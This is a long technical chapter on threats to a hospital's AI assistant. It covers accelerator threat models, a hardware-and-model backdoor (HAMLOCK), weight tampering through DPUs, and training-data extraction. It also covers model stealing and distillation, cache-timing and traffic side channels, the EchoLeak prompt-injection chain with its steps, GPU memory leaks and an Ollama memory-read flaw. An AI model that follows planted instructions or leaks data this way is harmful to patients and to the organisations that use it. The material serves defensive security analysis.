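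Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *MgX*, trust only the accelerator. They treat the host processor and all memory outside the chip as hostile, and aim to protect the inputs, outputs, training data, weights and intermediate results. They consider the network's architecture public. To hide a block of data *U* before it leaves the chip, the accelerator computes

*V* = *U* ⊕ AES*ₖ*(*PA* ‖ *VN*)

and stores *V* in memory. AES is a standard cipher, *k* is a secret key, *PA* is the memory address and *VN* is a version number that changes with every write to that address. The symbol ‖ joins the address and the version number, and ⊕ combines the cipher's output with the data bit by bit. The accelerator also stores a short tag computed with a secret key, which lets it detect altered data. Because the tag depends on the version number, an attacker can't put back an old block together with its old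 tag.

General-purpose processors have to store the version numbers in memory and protect them too, which takes time. A neural-network accelerator moves large blocks in a predictable order, so it can work out the version numbers from a few counters on the chip. Hua and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 1% in simulation, compared with 20–30% for existing schemes. Designers are more willing to treat memory as untrusted when protecting it causes little slowdown.

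*Seculator* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2022) treats the package containing the main processor, the accelerator and their caches as trusted. The attacker may be the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides a machine among tenants), a malicious program or a person with physical access to the memory or its bus. This attacker can read, alter or replay data, or pose as another party. In the basic design, the attacker can also observe the order of memory addresses and try to work out the model from it. A proposed extended version makes this harder, for example by running a dummy network between the real computations.

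*Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) treats everything on the accelerator chip as trusted, and off-chip memory, interconnection buses and peripheral channels as hostile. An attacker may monitor, intercept, modify or replay anything that crosses them, using physical equipment or malicious software. This wording is broad enough to cover PCIe and the links between accelerators.

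*SESAME* (Banerjee, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2020) includes both fellow tenants and the operator in its threat model. Users choose whether tenants take turns on the accelerator or share it at the same time, whether the model is secret, and whether the inputs are secret. If tenants take turns, the next one may find leftover data in the accelerator's scratchpads (small on-chip working memories). If tenants run at the same time, they also share instruction queues and execution units, through which one may learn about another. The protections slow the accelerator by 3.96% to 34.87%, depending on which ones the user needs.

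Banerjee and colleagues list fourteen vulnerabilities and leave five of them to the surrounding platform. They assume this platform has a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading or altering the code and data inside. They encrypt off-chip memory so that an attacker who reads it learns nothing from the contents. Their prototype does not detect changes to that memory or hide the sequence of addresses on the bus.

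The next table compares the threat-model sections of the four papers. Its fourth column covers side channels, which are unintended sources of information, here a chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions.

| Threat model | Trusted parts | Off-chip memory and buses | Power and electromagnetic side channels | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | The accelerator | Hostile | Excluded, with a reason | Not mentioned |
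| Banerjee and colleagues | The accelerator, its compiler and driver, and the host's TEE | Hostile to secrecy; alteration and address-watching left out | Excluded as "orthogonal" | Stated forms of denial of service excluded |
| Shrivastava and Sarangi | The package with processor, accelerator and caches | Hostile; address-watching covered only in the extended version | Excluded, no reason given | Not mentioned |
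| Xuan and colleagues | All on-chip parts | Hostile | Excluded, no separate reason given | Not mentioned |

None of the four sections mentions HBM, which holds most of the hospital's secrets while the assistant runs. HBM sits in the same package as the GPU but on separate chips. Drawing the trust boundary at the package, as Shrivastava and Sarangi do, would make HBM trusted, whereas drawing it at the chip, as Xuan and colleagues do, would make HBM hostile and in need of encryption. The hospital therefore has to write down which boundary it means, because "the GPU is trusted" could mean either.

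### When is an exclusion justified?

Every threat model excludes some attacks, and the analyst needs to know whether the reasons apply to her own system. Banerjee and colleagues exclude denial of service by an attacker who compromises the accelerator's management software or tampers with the network between the client, the host and the accelerator. They give no reason, but the exclusion makes sense because no change to a chip can let it deliver answers after someone cuts its network connection. The hospital has to prepare for that attack in another way, such as arranging a second site.

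They also exclude a malicious program that runs on the accelerator and slows other tenants by competing for shared resources. This exclusion is much harder to justify, because the fellow tenant is one of the main attackers in their threat model and their design already divides queues between tenants to stop leaks. Similar limits on each tenant's memory bandwidth might also reduce denial of service. The exclusion probably reflects the project's focus on secrecy, which is reasonable for a research paper, but a hospital that shares a GPU should include the attack in its own threat model.

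Banerjee and colleagues leave changes to memory and observation of addresses out of their threat model. They argue that both attacks require physical access, which a guarded data centre prevents, and that designers can add existing defences to the memory controller. The first reason fails if an attacker can change memory remotely through another device in the machine. The second is sound as long as someone adds the defences.

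Hua and colleagues argue that recovering weights or inputs accurately from power or electromagnetic signals would be far harder than recovering a small cryptographic key. That is plausible for billions of weights, but their accelerator also holds small keys, including the one that encrypts its memory. An attacker who recovered that key from the power signal could decrypt the weights without measuring each one. The hospital's better reason to exclude the attack is that a remote customer or an ordinary tenant has no probe beside the chip, though this does not rule out an attack by the operator, who owns the building.

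Whether an assumption is safe may also depend on who owns the model. Hua and colleagues can ignore attempts to discover a model's architecture because they treat it as public. The hospital can do the same, since it started from a public model. Banerjee and colleagues treat the structure of a private model as a secret, and a company with an unpublished architecture would need to make the same assumption.

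Precedent is a weak reason to leave something out of a threat model. Xuan and colleagues say that their threat model is consistent with earlier ones, and like two of those earlier papers, they concentrate on confidentiality and integrity. Yet they motivate their work with autonomous vehicles and healthcare, where a late answer can injure someone. Shrivastava and Sarangi leave out networks that skip computations depending on the values in the data, "like all prior work", although Hua and colleagues had already tested their encryption scheme with several forms of this. When a designer cites precedent, the analyst should find the original reason and check whether it still holds.

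All four designs assume that the accelerator itself is sound. Banerjee and colleagues rely on a trusted manufacturer to rule out hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes an attack called HAMLOCK that divides a backdoor between the model and the chip. Researchers changed at most three neurons in the model and added two small circuits to the hardware. In the simplest version of the attack, the model misclassified every image that contained the attacker's trigger. Without the malicious chip, the trigger caused the altered model to misclassify fewer than 1% of those images, so tests of the model alone would miss the backdoor.

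The hospital has no practical way to inspect the circuits of a rented GPU, so it can reasonably exclude this attack and record that it trusts the manufacturer. A company that orders custom chips for a medical device from an outside foundry has much less justification for excluding it, because the company chooses the supplier and can set conditions for the work.

The New Indian Express' *AI chips inside everyday devices emerge as new cyber risk* gives another reason to examine the assumption. It reports that researchers got six of seven tested AI accelerators to carry out privileged operations for malicious apps. An accelerator can keep its own memory secret and still let an attacker misuse its access to the rest of the machine. The tests covered chips in phones and other small devices rather than data-centre GPUs, so they don't show how the hospital's own hardware would behave. But they do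 show that an analyst who checks who can access an accelerator should also check which other parts of the machine it can access.

### The computers beside the computer

A server contains small computers that its users never see. A baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators monitor and reconfigure the server remotely, even when it is switched off. A data processing unit (DPU) takes over networking, encryption and security work from the main processor. Neither runs the model, so an analyst who diagrams only the programs that handle a doctor's question could easily miss them.

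A DPU may have direct memory access, which lets a device read and write host memory without the main processor handling each transfer. In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Lyakhov and Michael bypassed the check that should allow only approved software to start on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU, installed malicious code that loads at start-up, and used the DPU's direct memory access to attack the host's memory.

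In October 2026 Eclypsium, the security firm where Lyakhov works, showed what such access could do to an AI model. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) presents the work as a partnership with NVIDIA. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the researchers remotely changed a model's weights and greatly raised the probability it assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on the compromised hardware produced advice for a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The researchers said the attack took less than a minute and that the user would notice nothing.

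The attack has substantial preconditions. The attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach the DPU or the BMC, and someone must have disabled certain security settings. She also needs some technical skill, though many AI agents can help with that, according to CNN. An administrator or an intruder on the provider's management network might meet these conditions, but an ordinary remote customer of the hospital's assistant would not.

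An NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that the company had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry didn't already know. The spokesperson added that strong memory access protections, which restrict the memory a device can reach, can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that the effect of such controls depends on how customers configure and use them. Both companies can be right, because the attack can still work on a machine where nobody has switched the protections on.

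Eclypsium sells protection for servers and AI infrastructure, so it benefits when customers worry about this kind of attack. But two independent hardware specialists reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct-memory-access attacks. This supports NVIDIA's point that the method is not new, and makes it more likely that the method works on other companies' hardware, as Eclypsium claims.

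The main effect was on integrity, because the model gave altered answers. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) likewise reports Eclypsium's warning that a small change during operation could lead a model to produce insecure code. Neither example involved stolen data or an outage. But according to the CNN report, an attacker with access to the DPU can read memory as well as modify it, which would expose patient prompts in host memory. An attacker who can overwrite the inference server's code could presumably also crash it.

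Other reports connect auxiliary processors more directly with both goals. According to GBHackers' (2025) account of an NVIDIA advisory, a flaw in the management controller of NVIDIA's Hopper HGX systems could allow both theft of model weights and permanent denial of service. The attacker would first need administrative access to the baseboard management controller (BMC), which may not be very hard to get on a poorly maintained server. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* says that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and wrote nine working exploits.

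A tenant may also have a route. Cyber Security News reports that NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in BlueField-3 software in July 2026 that lets an attacker write to unintended memory locations and possibly run her own code. The attack scenario involves a user of a virtual machine, which is what many cloud customers rent, so the table marks the management controllers as exposed to tenants. That row should also cover DPUs. If the provider has installed NVIDIA's fix and kept tenants off the management network, the hospital can reasonably change that entry to "trusted".

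The hospital can't check these settings from its own account, so it should ask the provider whether memory access protections are on, who can reach the BMCs and DPUs, and how quickly the provider installs firmware updates. If the provider won't answer, the analyst should leave both entries open and assume that an intruder on the management network can read the hospital's prompts and stop its server.

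## How does an AI service leak information without anyone breaking into it?

An intruder on the provider's management network has to defeat some protection to read the hospital's prompts, but other attackers can learn secrets from a service that is working as its engineers intended. They may study the model's answers, time its responses, watch the encrypted traffic between a doctor's browser and the gateway, or send the hospital a document and wait for the assistant to read it.

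| What the attacker uses | Access needed | What may leak | Whose secret it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, to learn about training data | An account | Whether a record was in the training data, or the text itself | The people in the training data |
| Answers, to copy the model | One or more accounts and many queries | The model's abilities, or some of its weights | The operator |
| Response times | An account on a service whose users share a cache | Whether someone recently sent a particular text | The user |
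| Encrypted traffic | A view of the user's network connection | The topic of a conversation | The user |
| Documents that the assistant reads | A way to send the user a document | Anything the assistant can retrieve | The user and the people whom the records describe |

### Was this record in the training data?

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the developers trained the model on it. A model usually gives higher probability to text from its training data than to similar text from elsewhere. Researchers measure this probability with the loss, a number that falls as the probability rises. The simplest attack flags a record as training data if its loss is below a threshold.

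The attacker's advantage is

advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate,

where the true-positive rate is the share of training records that she flags correctly, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records that she flags by mistake. Suppose she tests 1,000 notes from the hospital's training data and 1,000 similar notes that the hospital never used. If she flags 600 of the training notes and 400 of the others, her advantage is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Someone who flagged notes by tossing a coin would have an advantage of about zero.

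An attacker with an advantage of 0.2 may still be unable to identify anyone with confidence. If she tests 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are in the training data, she flags 600 correctly and 39,600 wrongly, so fewer than 2% of her flags are right. Another attack might flag ten of the 1,000 patients and nobody else. Its advantage is only 0.01, but it exposes those ten patients with certainty. The analyst should therefore measure how many training records an attack finds when it produces almost no false positives, as well as its overall advantage.

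Strong membership inference attacks account for the fact that some text is easy to predict whether or not a model has trained on it. In the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), the attacker trains reference models, some with the record in question and some without, and checks which group's losses on that record the target model's loss resembles. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested LiRA at a larger scale than anyone had before. They trained more than 4,000 models on web text, with between 10 million and about a billion weights each.

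They scored each attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training record above a random outside record. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the target model went through its training data once, as is common in large training runs, the best AUC was 0.699, and the model with a billion weights gave only 0.553. Earlier studies had reported about 0.8 with much simpler attacks, but many of them had used newer text as the outside records, so an attack could score well by telling old text from new.

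The attack was more successful when training data was repeated. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Engineers who adapt a public model to a small set of notes often train on the notes several times. An attacker who starts from the same public model would also need less compute to train reference models, because they would only have to repeat the hospital's extra training. The results for web text may therefore understate the risk to the hospital's clinical notes.

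The version of LiRA in these tests needs the loss, which an attacker can compute if the service returns the probability of each token. The hospital's gateway has no reason to return probabilities to a doctor. Differential privacy gives a firmer guarantee by adding noise during training, which limits how much any single record can change the resulting model. If the training satisfies the definition with parameter ε, no attacker's advantage can exceed

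(exp(ε) − 1) / (exp(ε) + 1),

which is about 0.24 for ε = 0.5. The noise usually makes the model less accurate, so the hospital would have to check that the assistant remained good enough for clinical use.

### Recovering the training text

In training-data extraction, the attacker gets the model to reproduce text from its training data that she may never have seen. Models memorise some passages well enough to continue them word for word. The standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training data and counts a success if the model produces the other 50 exactly.

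In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract whole books from four commercial models. In August and September 2025, they gave each model the opening of a book, repeatedly asked for more, and measured how much of the book appeared in long, nearly word-for-word stretches of the output. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Only Gemini and Grok complied without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter.

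The Harry Potter result is close to a worst case. The researchers mostly chose books that an openly available model had already memorised heavily, and even then most experiments on the eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less of the text. They also used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the four companies.

A patient's note probably appears on fewer web pages than a famous novel, which should make it harder to extract. But doctors often copy text from one note into the next, so the hospital's training data may contain the same paragraph dozens of times. The researchers could check the model's output against books they owned, but an attacker who obtains a plausible psychiatric note can't easily tell whether the model memorised it or made it up.

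Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about their results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of the 90 days, their method still worked on some of the systems. All four models are now more than a year old, and newer models may leak less or more. But the experiment shows that refusals and output filters, which AI companies use to stop this kind of leak, can fail in a commercial product.

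The hospital holds all the notes, so it can compare each answer with them before the doctor sees it and block long matches, although a paraphrase would get through. Removing names and repeated passages before training would reduce what the model can memorise. The hospital should also test for extraction separately from membership inference, because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a record could be extracted and how vulnerable it was to membership inference.

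### Copying the model

The operator's own secret is the model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, were the first to recover exact weights from commercial language models through their public interfaces. They exploited the shape of the final layer, which turns *h* internal numbers into a score for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary:

scores = **W** · *g*(*p*).

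Here *p* is the prompt, *g*(*p*) is the list of *h* internal numbers, and **W** is a table of weights with *l* rows and *h* columns. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*, so the scores can't vary freely. With 100,000 tokens and *h* = 2,048, every list of 100,000 scores is a combination of the same 2,048 columns. Once an attacker has collected 2,048 sufficiently varied lists, she can compute any new one from those she already has. From this she learns *h*, and she can also use the lists to recover **W**, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

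The attack recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. Carlini and colleagues estimated that recovering the same layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000 in queries. The attack depended on interfaces that returned the probabilities of a few likely tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. Even with the original interfaces, the attack could recover only a small part of the model.

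A competitor may not need a model's weights if it can build another model that behaves in much the same way. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". AI companies do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. When another company does it covertly and against the provider's terms of service, it is called model extraction.

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese AI laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign it attributes to MiniMax, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, the company reported further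 campaigns by seven laboratories and gave totals for five:

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The periods differ, so the totals don't show who was most active at a given time. DeepSeek averaged over 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's rate. The Alibaba figure also needs some care. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic had earlier counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If both counts used the same method, Alibaba averaged about 2.2 million exchanges a day from 6 June to the end of July, close to Anthropic's reported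 peak of nearly 3 million. That is possible, but Anthropic may also have attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after its first count.

The laboratories especially wanted the models' hidden reasoning, the text a model produces before its answer, because it makes good training material. Some services encrypt this text and send the customer the encrypted block, which the customer's software returns with the next request. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, attackers took blocks from one conversation and asked a model in another conversation to reveal the contents. The service held the key and did not check carefully enough who was presenting a block or in what context, so the attackers did not need to break the encryption.

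OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users in July 2026, but did not say how many succeeded or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. Independent researchers had meanwhile found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After reporting their attacks to the companies, the researchers could no longer carry them out.

### How strong is the evidence for the distillation campaigns?

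Anthropic bases its attribution of the campaigns on account data, network addresses and request records that outsiders can't inspect. It also competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the campaigns to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Others have made similar accusations. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

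Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, then published a joint advisory in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six companies, five of which Anthropic had also accused, and judged that distillation was the core of those companies' AI development. At least one detail can't be right as written, because the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. Moonshot had denied in July that it created its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

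The accounts together make it likely that large-scale collection took place, but they show much less about what the student models gained from it. A count of exchanges includes failed attempts and requests of little training value, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how well the resulting models would have performed without the copied data. Anthropic reports that in its own research a student model could improve significantly from fewer exchanges than these laboratories collected, but that result doesn't measure how much any particular Chinese model gained.

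The campaigns also exposed users' secrets. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and shown the customers Claude's answers. In one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests. These requests included working passwords from several large companies, and the customers who sent them to Moonshot had no reason to think Anthropic would receive them. A hospital that uses an outside model should therefore ask the supplier which other companies process its prompts.

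Defenders try to identify the attacker or make the answers less useful to her. Anthropic looks for coordinated accounts, demands proof of identity from suspicious customers, and shows summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the original text. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A company could do this by mistake to a legitimate customer who trusts the answers, which could be dangerous if the customer is a hospital.

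Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, cites "early evidence" that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company describes the improvement as a 10- to 100-fold fall in reasoning tokens extracted, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and they can include only the extraction it detects. A student model can also learn from the visible answers, which the reasoning-token figure doesn't measure.

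The hospital can spot theft more easily because it has only a few thousand known users. An account that asks tens of thousands of varied questions would stand out, though a thief who works slowly through several logins might not.

### What response times reveal about other users

Many services keep a prompt's KV cache after finishing the answer. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses the stored results, skips that part of prefill and starts answering sooner. This is called prefix caching. The server can reuse only an identical beginning, because each token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it.

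The saving is large enough to notice. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token of the prompt, so the hospital's model, with 70 billion weights, needs about 1,400 trillion operations for a 10,000-token prompt. If each of the four GPUs performs 400 trillion operations a second, prefill takes nearly 0.9 seconds. With almost the whole prompt in the cache, it takes a small fraction of that time.

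If users share the cache, one user can test a guess about another's prompt. She sends the guessed text and times how long the answer takes to start. A fast start suggests that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. She can do this with an account and a timer, without seeing the other user's traffic. But she can only confirm text she can guess from the first word onward. Her own request also puts the guess into the cache, so she can't simply repeat the test to check a doubtful result.

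Form letters and fixed templates make guessing easier, because an attacker may have to guess only a name or a diagnosis. The hospital's application adds the standing instructions to every prompt, so a curious clerk wouldn't need to know them. If the user's question came straight after the instructions, she could test whether a colleague had just asked about a particular person's HIV result. Starting each user's prompts with a different secret random value would stop her, because no two users' prompts would begin the same way.

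In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (February 2025), Gu, Li and colleagues used statistical tests to look for caching in commercial services. They found caches shared across all users at seven providers, including OpenAI. The conditions for the leak therefore existed in real services, which the researchers describe as potential leakage of users' prompts. Providers can change their caching at any time, so a customer needs a current answer from the provider or a new test.

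Gu and colleagues also used the timing to find evidence that OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for searching, is a decoder-only transformer, a detail OpenAI had not published. In a decoder-only model, each token depends only on earlier tokens, so the server can reuse its results for a beginning that two texts share. If tokens also depended on later ones, a different ending would change the results for the whole text and the server couldn't reuse them.

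The direct defence is to give each user or customer a separate cache, though this slows the service somewhat. With a cache per customer, requests from the same customer can still reuse each other's results. The hospital would need a cache per user to stop the clerk, because a cache per customer would only keep out people from outside the hospital.

### What an eavesdropper learns from encrypted traffic

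An eavesdropper has no account and no access to the AI provider's machines, so she fits none of the attacker positions in the analyst's hardware table. She may run the Wi-Fi in a café where a doctor is working, or be employed by an internet provider. TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic, hides the words from her but not the size and timing of each packet.

Chatbots reveal more through packet sizes and timing than ordinary web pages do because they usually send the answer as the model produces it. Suppose each token is one word and travels in its own packet. The phrase "stop warfarin before surgery" would travel in packets carrying 4, 8, 6 and 7 letters, plus a fixed amount of other data. Many phrases fit those four numbers, but a long answer produces hundreds of packet sizes, along with the pauses between packets. A classifier trained on enough examples can learn which patterns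 tend to occur with a given topic.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested this at Microsoft on 28 popular language models from major providers. Their classifiers used packet sizes and timing to separate conversations on a sensitive topic, such as money laundering, from other traffic. The classifiers often scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) with recall (the share of conversations on the topic that are flagged).

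A classifier with a high score may still be impractical for surveillance, because few conversations concern any one sensitive topic. If about 100 in a million do, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce nearly 10,000 false accusations. McDonald and Bar Or therefore also considered a case with 10,000 other conversations for every one on the topic. For many models, they achieved 100% precision while finding 5–20% of the target conversations. At that rate, an eavesdropper monitoring a million conversations would flag between 5 and 20 of the 100 or so on the topic, and none of the others.

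The attack identifies a topic chosen in advance and does not recover the text. It may also work less well at the hospital, where nearly all conversations are medical. It is probably harder to tell a question about HIV drugs from one about heart drugs than to tell a question about money laundering from one on an unrelated subject. But the eavesdropper may already know which patient the doctor is seeing, in which case even a rough indication of the topic could reveal a diagnosis.

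McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. Random padding adds filler of varying length, token batching sends several tokens together, and packet injection adds dummy packets. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely. Padding, for example, disguises a packet's size but doesn't change when it is sent.

The hospital could go further and send each answer in one piece, padded to one of a few standard lengths. That would hide the pattern of individual tokens, although the eavesdropper could still time the whole response. But a doctor would wait nearly six seconds for the first word of a 500-token answer. The hospital might reasonably accept that delay for staff who work outside its own network and keep the faster display for those inside it.

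### Instructions hidden in a document

The clerk and the eavesdropper can each learn only a little about a prompt. An attacker who uses prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a document the assistant reads, may be able to obtain whole records. If the assistant can also send data out of the hospital, the planted instructions can make it send those records to the attacker.

*EchoLeak* (2025) analyses an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. The attacker had no account in the company and couldn't query Copilot. She only needed to send an employee an email. The attack then worked as follows:

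1. The email arrives with instructions for the assistant in its text.
2. The employee later asks Copilot for some sensitive information, and Copilot processes the email along with the material it needs.
3. Copilot's answer contains a link to an image, with the sensitive information encoded in the image's web address.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically, and the request carries the information to the attacker.

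The employee doesn't have to click on anything or even open the email. Each event looks ordinary in a log: an email came in, someone asked a question and a browser loaded a picture. The employee and her company bear most of the loss, while Microsoft, which operates the service, keeps its model and its own secrets.

The attack was possible even though Copilot already had a classifier that checked incoming text for planted instructions, a filter that removed certain external links from the output, and browser settings that blocked content from websites Microsoft had not approved. The classifier has the hardest task, because an attacker can word the same instruction in countless ways. Blocking external content doesn't require recognising the instruction, but it fails if an approved website forwards requests to another site.

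An attack can succeed only if the assistant reads an outsider's text, has access to private data, and has some way to send that data out. The hospital can't avoid outside text, since referral letters come from outside. But it can limit access to private data by letting the assistant retrieve only the record of the patient the letter is about. A planted instruction could then expose that patient's record but not the rest of the database.

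The third is the easiest to remove, because doctors don't need the assistant to display images or links from other websites. The hospital's engineers can make the application show answers as plain text and restrict the browser to contacting the hospital's own servers. If they later allow the assistant to send email or use outside tools, information will have a new way to leave the system, and the analyst should examine that route before the engineers turn the feature on.

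## How do secrets escape through memory, data channels and shared accelerators?

The hospital's engineers can stop the assistant from sending records to an outsider, but the records still pass through memory, interconnects and GPUs that the hospital doesn't own. A program may be able to read data that an earlier program left on the same hardware. Encryption can hide the data, but the pattern of traffic may still reveal something about the model or its users.

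### Memory that nobody cleared

A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU. A language model runs many short kernels for each token it produces. Each kernel keeps the numbers it uses most often in local memory, a small and very fast memory inside each of the GPU's compute units. When the kernel finishes, those numbers stay there until something overwrites them.

Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, found that on some GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, a kernel could read numbers left behind by the previous kernel, even if that kernel belonged to a different user. A GPU generally finishes one kernel before starting another, so an attacker who keeps submitting small kernels gets many chances to read what the victim's kernels have left.

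The researchers demonstrated the leak on AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop graphics card. It has 84 compute units with 65,536 bytes of local memory each, so one reading of all of them yields about 5.5 megabytes. The victim was chatting with a model of seven billion weights and 33 layers. Each query leaked about 181 megabytes, which is what one full reading per layer would give.

Most of this consisted of fragments of weights and intermediate results, far too little to rebuild the model. But the victim was using a public model, so the attacker could identify it from the fragments and download her own copy. After that she needed only the input to the final layer, the same layer that Carlini and colleagues exploited. The layer's weights took up 128 megabytes, but its input took up only 4 kilobytes and fitted entirely in local memory. She could therefore steal the input and use the weights she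 had downloaded to compute each token of the victim's answer.

The reconstructed text was close to the original, but some tokens were missing or repeated, and sometimes a related word replaced the right one, such as the name of a different technology company. An attacker who stole the hospital's answers this way might read the wrong drug name but would probably still learn what condition the doctor was treating.

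The attacker has to run programs on the same GPU while the victim is using it, but she doesn't need administrator rights. Sorensen and Khlaaf also observed the leak on multi-user Linux servers and between containers, which are meant to isolate programs running on the same machine. They did not demonstrate it in a commercial cloud. They thought many cloud customers were probably safe, since providers tend to give each one a whole GPU or a physically separate part of one, but couldn't confirm this because providers disclose little about their systems.

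The researchers also made the demonstration easier for the attacker by replacing one routine in the victim's software with a more conventional version, although they believed a more complex attack would work against the original.

The remedy is to clear local memory after every kernel, before any other kernel can run. One AMD driver for Linux already cleared the memory with a second kernel, but an attacker's kernel could run between the two. Users can add clearing code to their own kernels, but most GPU code is in libraries they did not write, and they have few tools to check that the clearing works.

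NVIDIA confirmed in 2024 that the flaw did not affect its GPUs, so the hospital's NVLink-connected GPUs should be safe from this attack. But more data could leak in a similar way whenever the provider hands a GPU to its next customer, because each of the hospital's four GPUs holds about 35 gigabytes of weights and part of the KV cache in HBM. The hospital's contract should therefore require the provider to clear HBM and host memory before anyone else can use the machine.

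### A false size in a model file

An ordinary software bug can expose memory to people who have no access to the hardware. Ollama is a popular free inference server that lets people run language models on their own machines. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes a flaw (CVE-2026-7482) that allowed a stranger to read an Ollama server's memory over the network.

Ollama lets users upload a model file and convert its weights to a different numerical precision. The file gives the dimensions of each table of weights, followed by the numbers. The conversion code did not check that the file contained as many numbers as the dimensions required. If a file declared a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns but supplied only 1,000 numbers, the code would read the other 999,000 from whatever came next in memory. Ollama then saved everything it had read as a new model, which an attacker could send to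 her own server with Ollama's normal upload function.

Ollama is written in Go, which normally stops a program from reading past its buffer, the block of memory reserved for a piece of data. According to The Hacker News' report on the flaw, the conversion code used a Go feature that switches off the language's memory protection. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but a small configuration change opens it to the internet, as The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026) explains.

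In Cyera's demonstration, an attacker read the server's memory while three users were talking to a model. She recovered their messages, the standing instructions of other models, and environment variables, which are settings that often contain passwords and keys. If engineers have connected a coding assistant to the server, the memory may also contain files and program output that the assistant has handled. The attacker needs no account, because Ollama does not require a login. She also leaves few signs, because the server doesn't crash or report an error.

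Estimates of how many servers are exposed vary widely:

- SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a scan carried out with Censys, a company that maps the internet. The Hacker News gives the result as 175,000 unique Ollama hosts.
- Cyera put the number at about 300,000 in May 2026.
- In July, Censys counted 267,915 addresses for 44 AI products together, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*. That is fewer than Cyera's figure for Ollama alone.
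- The security company Rapid7 found only 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reports.

The figures come from different methods, and a count of unique hosts may include machines that were open only briefly. None of the figures measures how many servers were running a vulnerable version. They show that thousands of servers accept commands from strangers, but the larger figures don't reliably indicate how many people this flaw put at risk.

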